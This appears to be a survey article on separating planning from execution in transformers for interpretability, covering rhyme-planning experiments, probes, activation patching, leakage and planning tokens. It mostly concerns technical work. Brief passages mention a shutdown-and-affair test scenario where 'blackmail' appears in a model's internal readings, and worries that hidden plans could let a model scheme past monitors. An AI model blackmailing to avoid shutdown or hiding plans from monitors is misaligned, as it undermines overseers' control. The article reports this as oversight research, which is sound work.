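# Separating planning from execution in transformers to make them easier to interpret

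## What separating planning from execution means and how it is tested

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the layers that pick the next token also determine what the passage as a whole will say. Researchers therefore find no part of the model that holds a passage's content separately from its wording. Several groups have tried to separate the two by building models in which one part forms an abstract plan and another turns it into tokens, moves in a game or cells of a puzzle grid. Ideally, people could read the plan and learn most of what matters about the model's next steps without tracing the rest of the computation. Whether a design achieves this depends on what counts as a plan and on how one tests whether the plan affects the output.

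### From text to the next token

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the process step by step. An embedding table first replaces each token of the text so far with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: for the current token, each of several attention heads computes a weight for every position up to and including this one, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the current vector. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It compares the vector with many learned patterns and adds a learned vector for each pattern that matches. For position i and layer l:

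mid = x(i, l−1) + Attention(x(1, l−1), …, x(i, l−1))

x(i, l) = mid + FeedForward(mid)

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, the program samples one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the procedure repeats.

Both blocks add to the vector rather than replacing it. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel because layers affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it. The channel has limited room. A single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, by their count, 100 times as many neurons as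 dimensions have already added to the same vector. The individual numbers in the vector also have no fixed meaning, since one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get identical behavior. Elhage and colleagues expect such vectors to be unusually hard to interpret.

Training adds to the mixture because the vector at position i has to support the prediction of token i+1, but attention heads at later positions also use it, so errors on much later tokens shape what it contains too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the training signal into three parts. "Direct" learning comes from the immediate next token. "Pre-caching" comes from later tokens, through attention to the current position. "Circuit sharing" arises because the same weights run at every position, so a feature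 useful at one position also appears at others.

How much pre-caching happens in practice is less clear. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compared ordinary transformers with "myopic" ones, which are trained so that errors on later tokens cannot adjust the computation at earlier positions. One test was an artificial task whose answer, at random positions, was a sum of sines of the ten preceding inputs. In one setting the ordinary model's error was 0.0030 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model had computed each sine in advance. On natural language, the gap between the two kinds of model was small at the size of GPT-2, which suggests that features useful for the next token mostly happened to help later ones as well. The gap was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, which is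 still small by present standards. The vector at one position can therefore be an unlabelled sum of information for the next word and for words well ahead.

### What counts as a plan

A plan is a representation, formed before the output it concerns, that fixes what the output should achieve or contain without fixing every token. Execution is the computation that turns a plan into particular tokens, moves or grid cells. For example, a model given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "She felt a sudden sense of fright," might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The model is planning if it settles on *night*, or just on the sound *-ight*, before it starts the second line. Many different lines could end in *night*, so the model still has to find the seven words that lead up to it, which is execution.

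A model may write its plan as text or hold it in a latent state, which is an internal vector. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call these explicit and implicit planning. They also divide the process into forward planning, which creates a representation of the goal word at an earlier position, and backward planning, which uses that representation to produce the words in between.

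*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a representation as a plan only if it causes a later word to appear and also causally shapes the words before it. Both conditions are needed because a later word can be predictable without any planning. For example, a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has a perfectly predictable future. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", some state at *Texas* may well cause *Austin* to appear, but *is* would have come next whatever the capital was, so the model did not choose it by working backward from *Austin*. By contrast, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be *an* only because *accountant* follows. Much of what people loosely call planning in language models would fail this standard.

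### The general form, and the strict one

Write x for the input, z for the plan and y for the output. Then

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | z, x)

The probability of an output given an input is a sum over all possible plans. Each term is the probability of the plan given the input, p(z | x), times the probability of the output given both the plan and the input, p(y | z, x). The first factor describes the planner and the second describes the executor.

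The equation is true of any variable z at all, including a useless one. If the executor ignores the plan, then p(y | z, x) is simply p(y | x) and the sum still comes out right. A designer who writes a model in this form has so far promised nothing. A strict split drops x from the second factor:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | z)

The executor receives only the plan, z, and, when it writes text, the tokens it has already written. Any information it uses from the input must therefore come through z.

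The same choice arises in concept-based models, which are mostly image classifiers that first predict human-understandable concepts (black wings, medium size) and then use them to predict a label, such as a bird species. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) writes the strict version as f(c), a function of the concepts c alone, and the loose version as f(c, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an unrestricted summary of the input. The strict version loses accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, which in practice it usually is. The problem is worse for language because a plan short enough to read will rarely hold every name and figure from a long prompt, which gives designers a strong practical reason to let the executor see x.

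### Three tests

A plan is *readable* if a person or a simple tool can state its content correctly. It is *causally used* if changing it changes the later output to match. For example, changing the planned last word of a line from *night* to *green* should make the line end in *green*, with different words leading up to it. A good split between planning and execution has little *leakage*, which is task information that reaches the output without passing through the plan.

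Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found models in which the coming rhyme can be read from the state at the line break, although changing that state barely affects the rhyme. In principle, a vector can also firmly steer the output without anyone being able to say what it contains. And a plan can be both readable and used while most of the interesting content bypasses it.

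Leakage is the least intuitive of the three, so a worked example may help. Suppose the plan is one of 8 labels. Picking one out of 8 takes three yes-or-no answers, so the plan carries at most 3 bits. Suppose also that the input fixes which of 64 equally likely outputs is correct, which takes 6 bits. If the system still gives the right output every time, then

information from the input that bypasses the plan = H(y | z) ≥ 6 − 3 = 3 bits

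where H(y | z) is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the plan is known. At least half of what determines the output never appears in the plan. Had the input left the choice open instead, so that any of 8 outputs would do for each label, the executor could have chosen by chance and nothing would have needed to leak.

In the same example, an executor that receives only the label can be right for at most 8 of the 64 outputs, an accuracy of 12.5%. Any higher accuracy must come from information beyond the label. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage similarly, as task accuracy above the best that any predictor could reach from the true concepts. Accuracy above that limit proves leakage, but a model can leak and still score below it.

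Information can bypass the plan through an extra connection from input to executor, which is easy to see on the diagram. It can also be hidden in the plan's own vector. If people read a plan as one of 8 labels while the executor receives several hundred continuous numbers, the vector can carry all 6 bits while the reader sees only 3. Rounding the vector helps, because it limits how much information can get through. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" versions that do this by passing on only a yes or no for each concept. For continuous vectors, the hidden information has to be estimated, and the estimates are unreliable. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) validated their measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to compute it.

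Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. When the concepts are incomplete, leakage may be the only way to get an accurate model, and suitable training can keep the model responsive when an expert corrects a concept. That seems right for a bird classifier, but it is less reassuring for someone trying to predict what a language model will do, because the number of leaked bits doesn't show what they determine. Three leaked bits are harmless if they choose between synonyms, but not if they choose who receives an email.

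### The tools

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read a given fact from a latent state. It can show that the state contains the information in an easily accessible form, but not that the model uses it, a limitation that Ferrando and colleagues stress. A probe may also learn the task by itself, so its score needs a baseline for comparison. Ma and Rui also ran their probe on ordinary text and found that, eight tokens ahead, it did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

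*Ablation* means removing or zeroing part of a model or its state and measuring what changes. It can show that the output depends on the part, but not what the part contains. Zeroing also puts the network in a state that may never occur in normal use, so some of the damage may come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the part. Substituting an average value is a milder option.

*Activation patching* replaces a latent state with one from another run, or with a perturbed copy. In an illustration from Ferrando and colleagues, patching a state from a run on "Paris is in" into a run on "Rome is in" changes the answer from Italy to France. Patching can show that a state's content pushes the output in a particular direction, so it is the most direct test of whether the model uses that content. It cannot rule out other routes to the output. A null result is also hard to interpret,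 because later components sometimes compensate for the change.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that represents a latent state as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which are similar but approximate a feed-forward block instead of reconstructing a vector. These methods can find content that nobody thought to probe for, but the labels may be wrong and the dictionary may lack features for some of what the state contains.

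A *random control* applies the same intervention to randomly chosen directions or features. It can show how much damage any change of that size does, but it can't by itself show what a plan means. Hanna and Ameisen found that zeroing random features sometimes lowered performance, while amplifying them did not improve it. A drop in performance after zeroing features is therefore weaker evidence for a plan than an improvement after amplifying them.

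All of these tools can mislead when researchers apply them to a single component. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets. The natural way to solve this task is to keep track of the last bracket still open, and earlier work had found attention patterns that matched this solution. Wen and colleagues found that models with at least 97% accuracy typically did not show the pattern, and they proved that even uniform attention, which favors no position, can be enough to solve the task. An attention pattern that looks interpretable may therefore be an accident of one training run, and a model may work well without one. Components may also have an effect only as a group. In one of Ma and Rui's rhyming models, patching any single attention head had no measurable effect, but patching five together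 did. The bracket task is a toy, and Wen and colleagues say their results do not contradict work that traces whole circuits.

### The gain on offer and the main doubt

If a split passed all three tests, an inspector could check one short plan instead of thousands of numbers per token in every layer. The plan would also exist before the output, so there would be time to stop a bad action. Hanna and Ameisen worry that planning hidden in ordinary activations could let a model scheme without alerting outside monitors. Plans that people can read would remove part of this risk, provided little information bypassed them.

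The main doubt is whether each module does the job it is named for. Training usually rewards the final output, regardless of which module did the planning. An executor with several layers can form its own plans, and a planner that passes on a rich vector can determine the exact wording, leaving the executor little to do. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a puzzle-solving network, has a "high-level" module that updates slowly and a "low-level" one that updates quickly. Its designers chose those labels, and only experiments on the trained network can establish whether they fit. The bracket models give some reason for caution, because standard training produced very different internal solutions to the same task even after Wen and colleagues had severely restricted the architecture.

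## Planning inside ordinary transformers

A transformer with no built-in planner may still learn to plan, so a design that adds a planner has to make plans easier to find than they already are in an ordinary transformer. Most of the evidence on learned planning comes from rhyming verse, where the last word of a line constrains the words before it and researchers can check the rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary.

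### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected the model to improvise, picking the rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. They trained a cross-layer transcoder (a transcoder whose features can write to all later layers) with 30 million features and traced which ones contributed to "rabbit".

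Important parts of the traced computation were at the line break. Features on the word "it" activated features for its rhyme sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like" in the middle of the line, where it could lead to "rabbit" at the end.

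The researchers then suppressed both planned words and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, one position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit" alone, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem whose first line ended in "light", the second line changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line no longer rhymes, so the injected word evidently outweighed the rhyme. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents a meaning more than an exact word.

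This is good evidence that the plan affects what the model writes, but the evidence that people can read such plans is weaker. The team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the transcoder lacked the right feature or because the model had not planned. The tracing method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases are the successes. A planned last word also reveals little about the rest of the line, so someone who read "rabbit" at the line break would not have learned that the line would be about hunger.

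### Models that encode the rhyme without using it

In May 2026, Ma and Rui looked for the same behavior in 14 open models: six sizes of Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), four of Gemma-3 (1 to 27 billion) and four of Llama-3 (1 to 70 billion). They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, which the model would write an average of eight tokens after the line break. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the first token of the new line. If information about the rhyme simply built up as the model wrote, this later position should give the better prediction.

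In Gemma-3, the line break gave the better prediction at every size, and its advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Qwen3 and Llama-3 showed no clear advantage up to 8 billion parameters, but the largest model in each family did. From the probes alone, most large models would seem to learn to plan at the line break.

The results from activation patching were very different. Ma and Rui ran each model on pairs of first lines, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the vector at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked which rhyme the second line used. When the patch succeeded, the second line had an ending like "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the share of lines that switched to the new rhyme when they patched all layers at once.

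| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break. Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that the rhyme depended on the vector at the last word in early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, that effect fell sharply and the effect at the line break rose, peaking at 63% at layer 33. Steering vectors, which add the average difference between two rhyme schemes instead of copying a whole state, showed the same shift in Gemma-3-27B but not in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

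The models that ignore the line break can probably do so because attention gives every later position direct access to "fright", the word they need to rhyme with. Ma and Rui point out that the line break may collect rhyme information just because it attends to the previous word, without any later computation using that information.

It is harder to explain why Gemma-3-27B does read it, but the route is fairly clear. The five attention heads that worked only as a group are in layers 28 and 30, and three of them attend almost exclusively from the line break to the last word. To isolate this route, Ma and Rui changed only the last word's vector, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an unmodified run. This switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector at the best layer. Random sets of heads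 had no effect.

Ma and Rui leave open what in the model's architecture or training produced this route. Size alone can't explain it, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama lacks it, and model family alone can't either, since Gemma-3-12B lacks it too. Gemma models treat the comma and the line break as separate tokens while the others merge them, but this alone can't explain the route because the smaller Gemmas also separate them and lack it. The finding that only one model uses this route applies only to the models tested. Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes at the line break in the older Gemma 2 9B, though not in Llama 3.1 8B.

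The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and success at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. It also tested the rhyme sound, which the first line already determines. Gemma-3-27B may therefore be storing the required sound at the line break and selecting the word later, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had specific candidate words active there.

Two other studies suggest that smaller models seldom commit to a word early. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones planned more reliably for a word like "accountant". On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the Claude experiment on four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting the feature for a rhyme word at the line break made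 the models write that word immediately, as the first word of the new line, in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme.

Jacopin had selected features by the words they promote, so his search could have missed a plan stored in some other form. He therefore also replaced the entire vector at the line break, in every layer, with one from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He takes the result to limit how far the Claude finding generalizes, not to refute it, which seems right because his models were much smaller.

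### A definition that also covers code

Rhyme is a narrow test, and a probe for rhymes is no help with a program. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, give a definition that applies to any text. Let y_n be the next token, y_m a later one, and f a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active in layer l at an earlier position t. The feature adds a direction W_l[f] to the vector. The model is planning for y_m if the same feature meets two conditions:

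1. *Future-token encoding.* Multiplying W_l[f] by the unembedding matrix puts y_m among the K highest-scoring tokens.
2. *Precursor influence.* Subtracting α·W_l[f] at that layer and position, for some α > 0, and regenerating the text changes y_n, changes at least one token between y_n and y_m, and removes y_m from the output.

A feature that meets the first condition but matters only immediately before y_m counts as improvisation. The definition leaves a case undecided if the intervention turns the output into nonsense, or if y_m already appears in the prompt, because the model might be copying it.

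Checking every feature at every position would take about 4 million tests per prompt, even in a model with 2 billion parameters. Nainani and colleagues first narrowed the candidates to a set of features that could recover at least 60% of the model's next-token prediction, then suppressed related features in groups. They applied this method to Gemma-2-2B, which completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both conditions for planning. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last step, so the small model produced an acceptable rhyme by improvising.

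The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. Among 60 short Python problems that it could solve, the method found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After naming the list, it wrote a comma instead of closing the bracket, partly because of a feature for the later "1". With that feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket and the program failed its test.

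Plans could also be wrong in ways that would help an inspector who could read them. The base version of the model, before training to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On one problem it had features for competing plans, one for a token in the correct formula and one for a minus sign from an incorrect formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature gave the correct formula.

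The method may count some features as plans when they aren't. In the tetrahedral numbers problem, the earliest feature it counts as a plan for the "2" in the final formula is in the first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. This kind of transformer reads from left to right, so the vector at "find" can't depend on the name of the problem, which comes later, and the feature can't be a plan for this formula. The second condition also tests only whether a token disappears. The Claude experiments are more convincing because they put a chosen word in its place.

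### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

Both kinds of study look for particular tokens. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, instead measured how much a model's computation on a prompt has in common with its later decisions, whatever they are about. They trained small GPT-style transformers and compressed blocks of their activations into single codes from a learned codebook. If A is the code for everything computed on the prompt and B the code for the final state behind a later token, their mutual information is

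I(A; B) = Σ_a,b p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

This measure is zero when knowing one code does not help guess the other. It is used only to compare positions within one experiment, because its absolute values depend on the codebook.

The planning horizon depended on the task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine one another, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value ten tokens ahead. In the other task, the model saw the connections of a random graph and had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The prompt computation stayed informative about later steps, and on short paths it carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The model may have been working backward from the goal, although the authors note that the second node is also less uncertain. Wu, Morris and Levine's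 sine task, which also rewarded early computation, fits the same pattern.

To test for what they call branch awareness, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave each graph two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the model wrote one correct path, they checked whether its earlier state also carried information about the other. On short paths, the state shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy, and on long paths 1.45 times as much. The state therefore distinguished the unused correct path from the decoy, but that doesn't mean the model compared the two correct paths before choosing one.

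Some designers hope to encourage planning by training a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. On long paths, this raised accuracy from 60% to 85% and the ratio from 1.45 to 1.82. On short paths, both figures were slightly lower than with ordinary training. Overall, the two kinds of training showed no consistent difference. None of these measurements involved changing the model's state, and the codes have no human-readable meaning. The measurements can show that a task calls for looking ahead, but they don't give a designer a plan to inspect.

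### Division by depth

Transformers also divide work between layers at a single position. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied tasks in which the model has to retrieve the answer from the prompt. They took the middle-layer vector at the final position of a prompt that asked for the city in a story. When they inserted it into a run on another story, about Bob in Paris, that ended in a different question, the model answered "Paris".

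That answer combines the question from the first prompt with the story from the second. If the inserted vector had already contained an answer, the model would have named the city from the first story. The middle layers had apparently encoded what to retrieve, and the later layers retrieved it from whatever text was present. Variengien and Winsor call the technique request-patching. They tested 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and forced each to divide the task this way. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the correct answer kept at least 70% of its original probability.

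This kind of request is quite close to a plan, because it specifies what the answer should be about but not the exact word, and it also works on a different story from the one it came from. But the later layers still have access to the whole prompt, so this is the loose form of the split between planning and execution. The tasks also need only a short answer that is already in the prompt.

Transformers can carry out a longer task as a series of steps across their layers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, studied 15 two-step tasks and found that models handled the steps one after the other, at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give an example from Claude Opus 4.5. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the value 21 became the top reading about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed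 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 came first only near the end. Patching at those depths confirmed that the model used the intermediate values. This order makes the computation easier to follow, but the model has no separate stage that sets out the steps before carrying them out.

### Deliberate content and routine processing

The arithmetic example comes from a larger attempt to find which of a model's internal states it could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues start from the idea that a vector contains a concept in usable form if, across many contexts, it makes the model more likely to say the corresponding word, either immediately or later. They measure this with a matrix for each layer l:

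J_l = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over a thousand prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Each entry of the matrix J_l gives the average effect of a small change in the vector h at layer l on the last layer's vector, at the same position or a later one. Averaging over many prompts removes effects peculiar to one context. Multiplying a vector by J_l and then by the unembedding matrix gives a ranked list of words. This method is called the Jacobian lens. A vector's J-space component is the part that a few of the lens's word directions can account for.

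In Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaningful words appeared in the lens readings from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the layers, after which the readings became predictions of the next token. About 25 word directions were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the vector. The lens also showed planned rhymes. At the start of the line after "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight", and the model ended that line with "coming fight". Swapping the "fight" direction for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

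The small J-space component carried much of the information the model used in tasks that needed an unstated intermediate step. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model first has to identify a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal representation changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 90 prompts like this, the researchers built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part redirected the answer in 61% of cases, although it made up only 10 to 15% of the representation's variance. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they prevented the change from re-entering the J-space, which suggests that little of the content relevant to these questions bypassed the readable part.

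For other tasks, the model used the same information by a different route. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A broader test removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely dropped, but accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest version, and sonnet writing became much worse.

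The model does seem to separate content it can report and reason with from processing that runs without that content, but this division doesn't match planning and execution well. Translation and the decoding of a simple cipher also depended heavily on the J-space, and those tasks look at least as much like execution as planning. Both kinds of content occupy the same vectors in the same layers, and the authors don't claim that the routine processing happens in separate, self-contained modules. The Spanish passage would also count as leakage, since editing the readable part did not change the language of the continuation.

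The lens can also show words for actions the model hasn't decided to take. In a test scenario where an AI assistant learns of an executive's affair and of its own upcoming shutdown, "leverage" and a fragment of "blackmail" appeared in the lens readings before Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 unmodified runs, though an inspector could easily have taken those words for a plan. The researchers also acknowledge that well-practiced misbehavior might bypass the J-space altogether. A more basic limitation is that the lens has directions only for single tokens, and many plans would take more than one to express.

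### A planning mechanism described in detail

One of the fullest accounts of learned planning comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network is recurrent, has about 1.3 million parameters, and updates its internal state several times before each move. It learned to play from rewards alone, with no built-in search procedure.

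Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the network would later move the player or push a box. The readings formed whole routes across the grid, and editing the representations behind them could steer the player along a different route. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. Certain channels of the network's state represent movement in particular directions, and learned filters extend a route square by square, forward from a box and backward from a target. The strength of the activations determines which of several competing routes the network keeps.

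This kind of analysis is much easier in the game than in language. Each square of the grid has a matching location in the network's state, so the researchers knew where to look for each part of a route. A move can go in only four directions, so they could list everything a step of the plan might contain before training any probes. Because the rules are exact, anyone can check whether a route solves the level. A paragraph has no fixed list of possible aims, and a planned sentence has no particular place in the vectors where an inspector would know to look.

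## Plans written as tokens before the text

Designers can train a model to write a short plan before each piece of text. This gives researchers a known place to look for the plan, as the grid did in Sokoban. The plan is a token or label in a fixed position, so they don't need a probe to find it. Most of these designs use the loose form of the split, so the model can still read the whole prompt.

### A label before each reasoning step

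Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, trained language models to write a label before each step of a worked solution. In one example, Chenny is 10, Alyana is four years younger than Chenny, and Anne is two years older than Alyana. Finding Anne's age takes two steps, 10 − 4 = 6 and 6 + 2 = 8, so the model should write a label before each.

Ordinary training solutions have no such labels, so the researchers first had to assign them. They split each solution at its line breaks and tried three methods:

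- *Arithmetic.* The label is the operation in the step, here minus and then plus.
- *K-means.* A language model processes the problem and its solution, and the method averages the last-layer vectors over the tokens of each step. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the steps into a few groups, and the group number is the label.
- *SQ-VAE.* A small network learns a compressed version of the same vectors and assigns each step to one of a few learned groups.

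They then inserted the labels into the solutions as new tokens. In the main experiments, each label took up six tokens, half of them the same before every step and half specific to the label. Training was ordinary fine-tuning on the longer solutions, which maximizes

log p(t₁, r₁, …, t_S, r_S, t_answer, y | x)

where x is the problem, each t is a label, each r is a reasoning step and y is the answer. The new tokens added less than 0.001% to the number of trainable parameters. On a new problem, the model writes its own labels.

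Extra tokens can help a transformer regardless of their meaning, because they give it more computation before the next step. To control for this, the researchers also trained models with the same uninformative token before every step. The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of math problems and, in the last column, on questions that need several facts.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH | AQUA | StrategyQA |
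|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | No labels | 12.5 | 1.3 | 27.2 | – |
| | Same token every time | 15.4 | 2.0 | 35.4 | – |
| | Arithmetic labels | 15.0 | 2.3 | 33.1 | – |
| | SQ-VAE labels | 15.8 | 3.3 | 34.3 | – |
| Llama 2 (7B) | No labels | 38.2 | 6.5 | 36.6 | 58.4 |
| | Same token every time | 38.5 | 6.7 | 37.8 | 59.1 |
| | Arithmetic labels | 39.5 | 5.6 | 38.2 | – |
| | SQ-VAE labels | 40.0 | 7.0 | 41.3 | 62.8 |
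| Llama 2 (13B) | No labels | 44.6 | 7.2 | 41.3 | 69.5 |
| | Same token every time | 47.9 | 7.9 | 42.5 | 70.3 |
| | Arithmetic labels | 41.9 | 4.6 | 35.8 | – |
| | SQ-VAE labels | 50.6 | 8.5 | 43.9 | 72.4 |

SQ-VAE labels raised Phi-1.5's average accuracy by 4.1 points, but the uninformative token alone accounts for 3.9 of them. For the two Llama models, the token accounts for 0.6 points of a 2.9-point gain and 1.5 points of a 3.2-point gain, so the content of the labels seems to help those models.

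The labels people can read were the least useful. Arithmetic labels did worse than the uninformative token in six of nine comparisons, and on the 13-billion-parameter model they did worse than no labels. The learned labels did better, but Xinyi Wang and colleagues don't say what the groups stand for. They showed that a simple classifier can predict a step's label from its text, more easily for SQ-VAE than for K-means, so the groups do reflect something in the steps. In their ethics statement, they call the learned labels "less interpretable" and leave improving them to future work.

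It is also unclear whether the labels help with planning. The researchers had GPT-4 sort the smaller Llama model's mistakes by type and checked its sorting by hand. With SQ-VAE labels, calculation errors fell on all three math datasets (from 8.1% to 5.0% on MATH), and so did errors in copying facts from the question. Logic errors barely changed on MATH and rose slightly on AQUA. A plan should help most with logic, so these labels may mainly improve execution.

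The researchers didn't report swapping labels to test for causal use, but they did measure attention. On average, learned labels received more attention than ordinary tokens (a weight of 0.0070 against 0.0043), while the uninformative tokens received much less (0.0009). This doesn't show that the model uses the label itself. As with the line break in Gemma-3-27B, the vector at that position can also hold other information from the problem, well beyond the 2.3 bits that a choice among five labels can carry. This is a practical concern because the uninformative token, which carries no bits as a label, still raised accuracy in every column of the table.

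### A label for each sentence

A separate planner avoids this problem if it passes on only the label. Cornille, Mai and colleagues (2024) worked with such a planner for Wikipedia text in *End-to-end Planner Training for Language Modeling*. Their group had introduced the planner earlier that year. A pretrained encoder turns every sentence in the training articles into a vector, and K-means groups the vectors into 1,024 clusters. Each sentence's label is the number of its cluster. The planner, a transformer with 116 million parameters, takes one vector for each earlier sentence in an article and learns to predict the next sentence's label.

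The predicted label then selects a learned vector, which an adapter adds to the language model's internal vectors at several layers while the model writes the sentence. The language model predicts each token from

p(token | labels so far, earlier sentences, earlier tokens of this sentence)

so it still reads all the preceding text for itself.

In the original version, the planner stopped learning once it could predict labels. Picking the top label is an all-or-nothing choice, so the language model's errors give no usable signal for adjusting the planner. Cornille and colleagues replaced the choice with a mixture:

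plan vector = Σ_a p(a) · E(a)

Here p(a) is the planner's probability for label a, and E(a) is that label's vector. The mixture changes smoothly with the probabilities, so both parts can train together. The table shows perplexity (lower is better), which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| What the language model receives | GPT-2 small | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|
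| Equal mixture of all labels (no plan) | 26.69 | 11.81 |
| Top label, planner fixed | 25.55 | 11.46 |
| Weighted mixture, planner fixed | 25.32 | 11.49 |
| Weighted mixture, planner joins training halfway | 25.23 | 11.37 |
| Weighted mixture, planner trains throughout and keeps practicing label prediction | 25.24 | 11.42 |

The plan clearly helps, but joint training adds little. On GPT-2, most of the improvement over the original version came from the mixture alone, before the planner had changed. Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps of a tenth of a point mean little.

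Mixing the labels brings a small gain but makes the plan harder to read. Two sentences with the same top label can now give the language model different vectors, because their other 1,023 probabilities differ, and someone who reads only the top label misses this. Linear probes predicted upcoming tokens better from the mixed vector than from the vector of a single label, which confirmed that the mixture contains more information.

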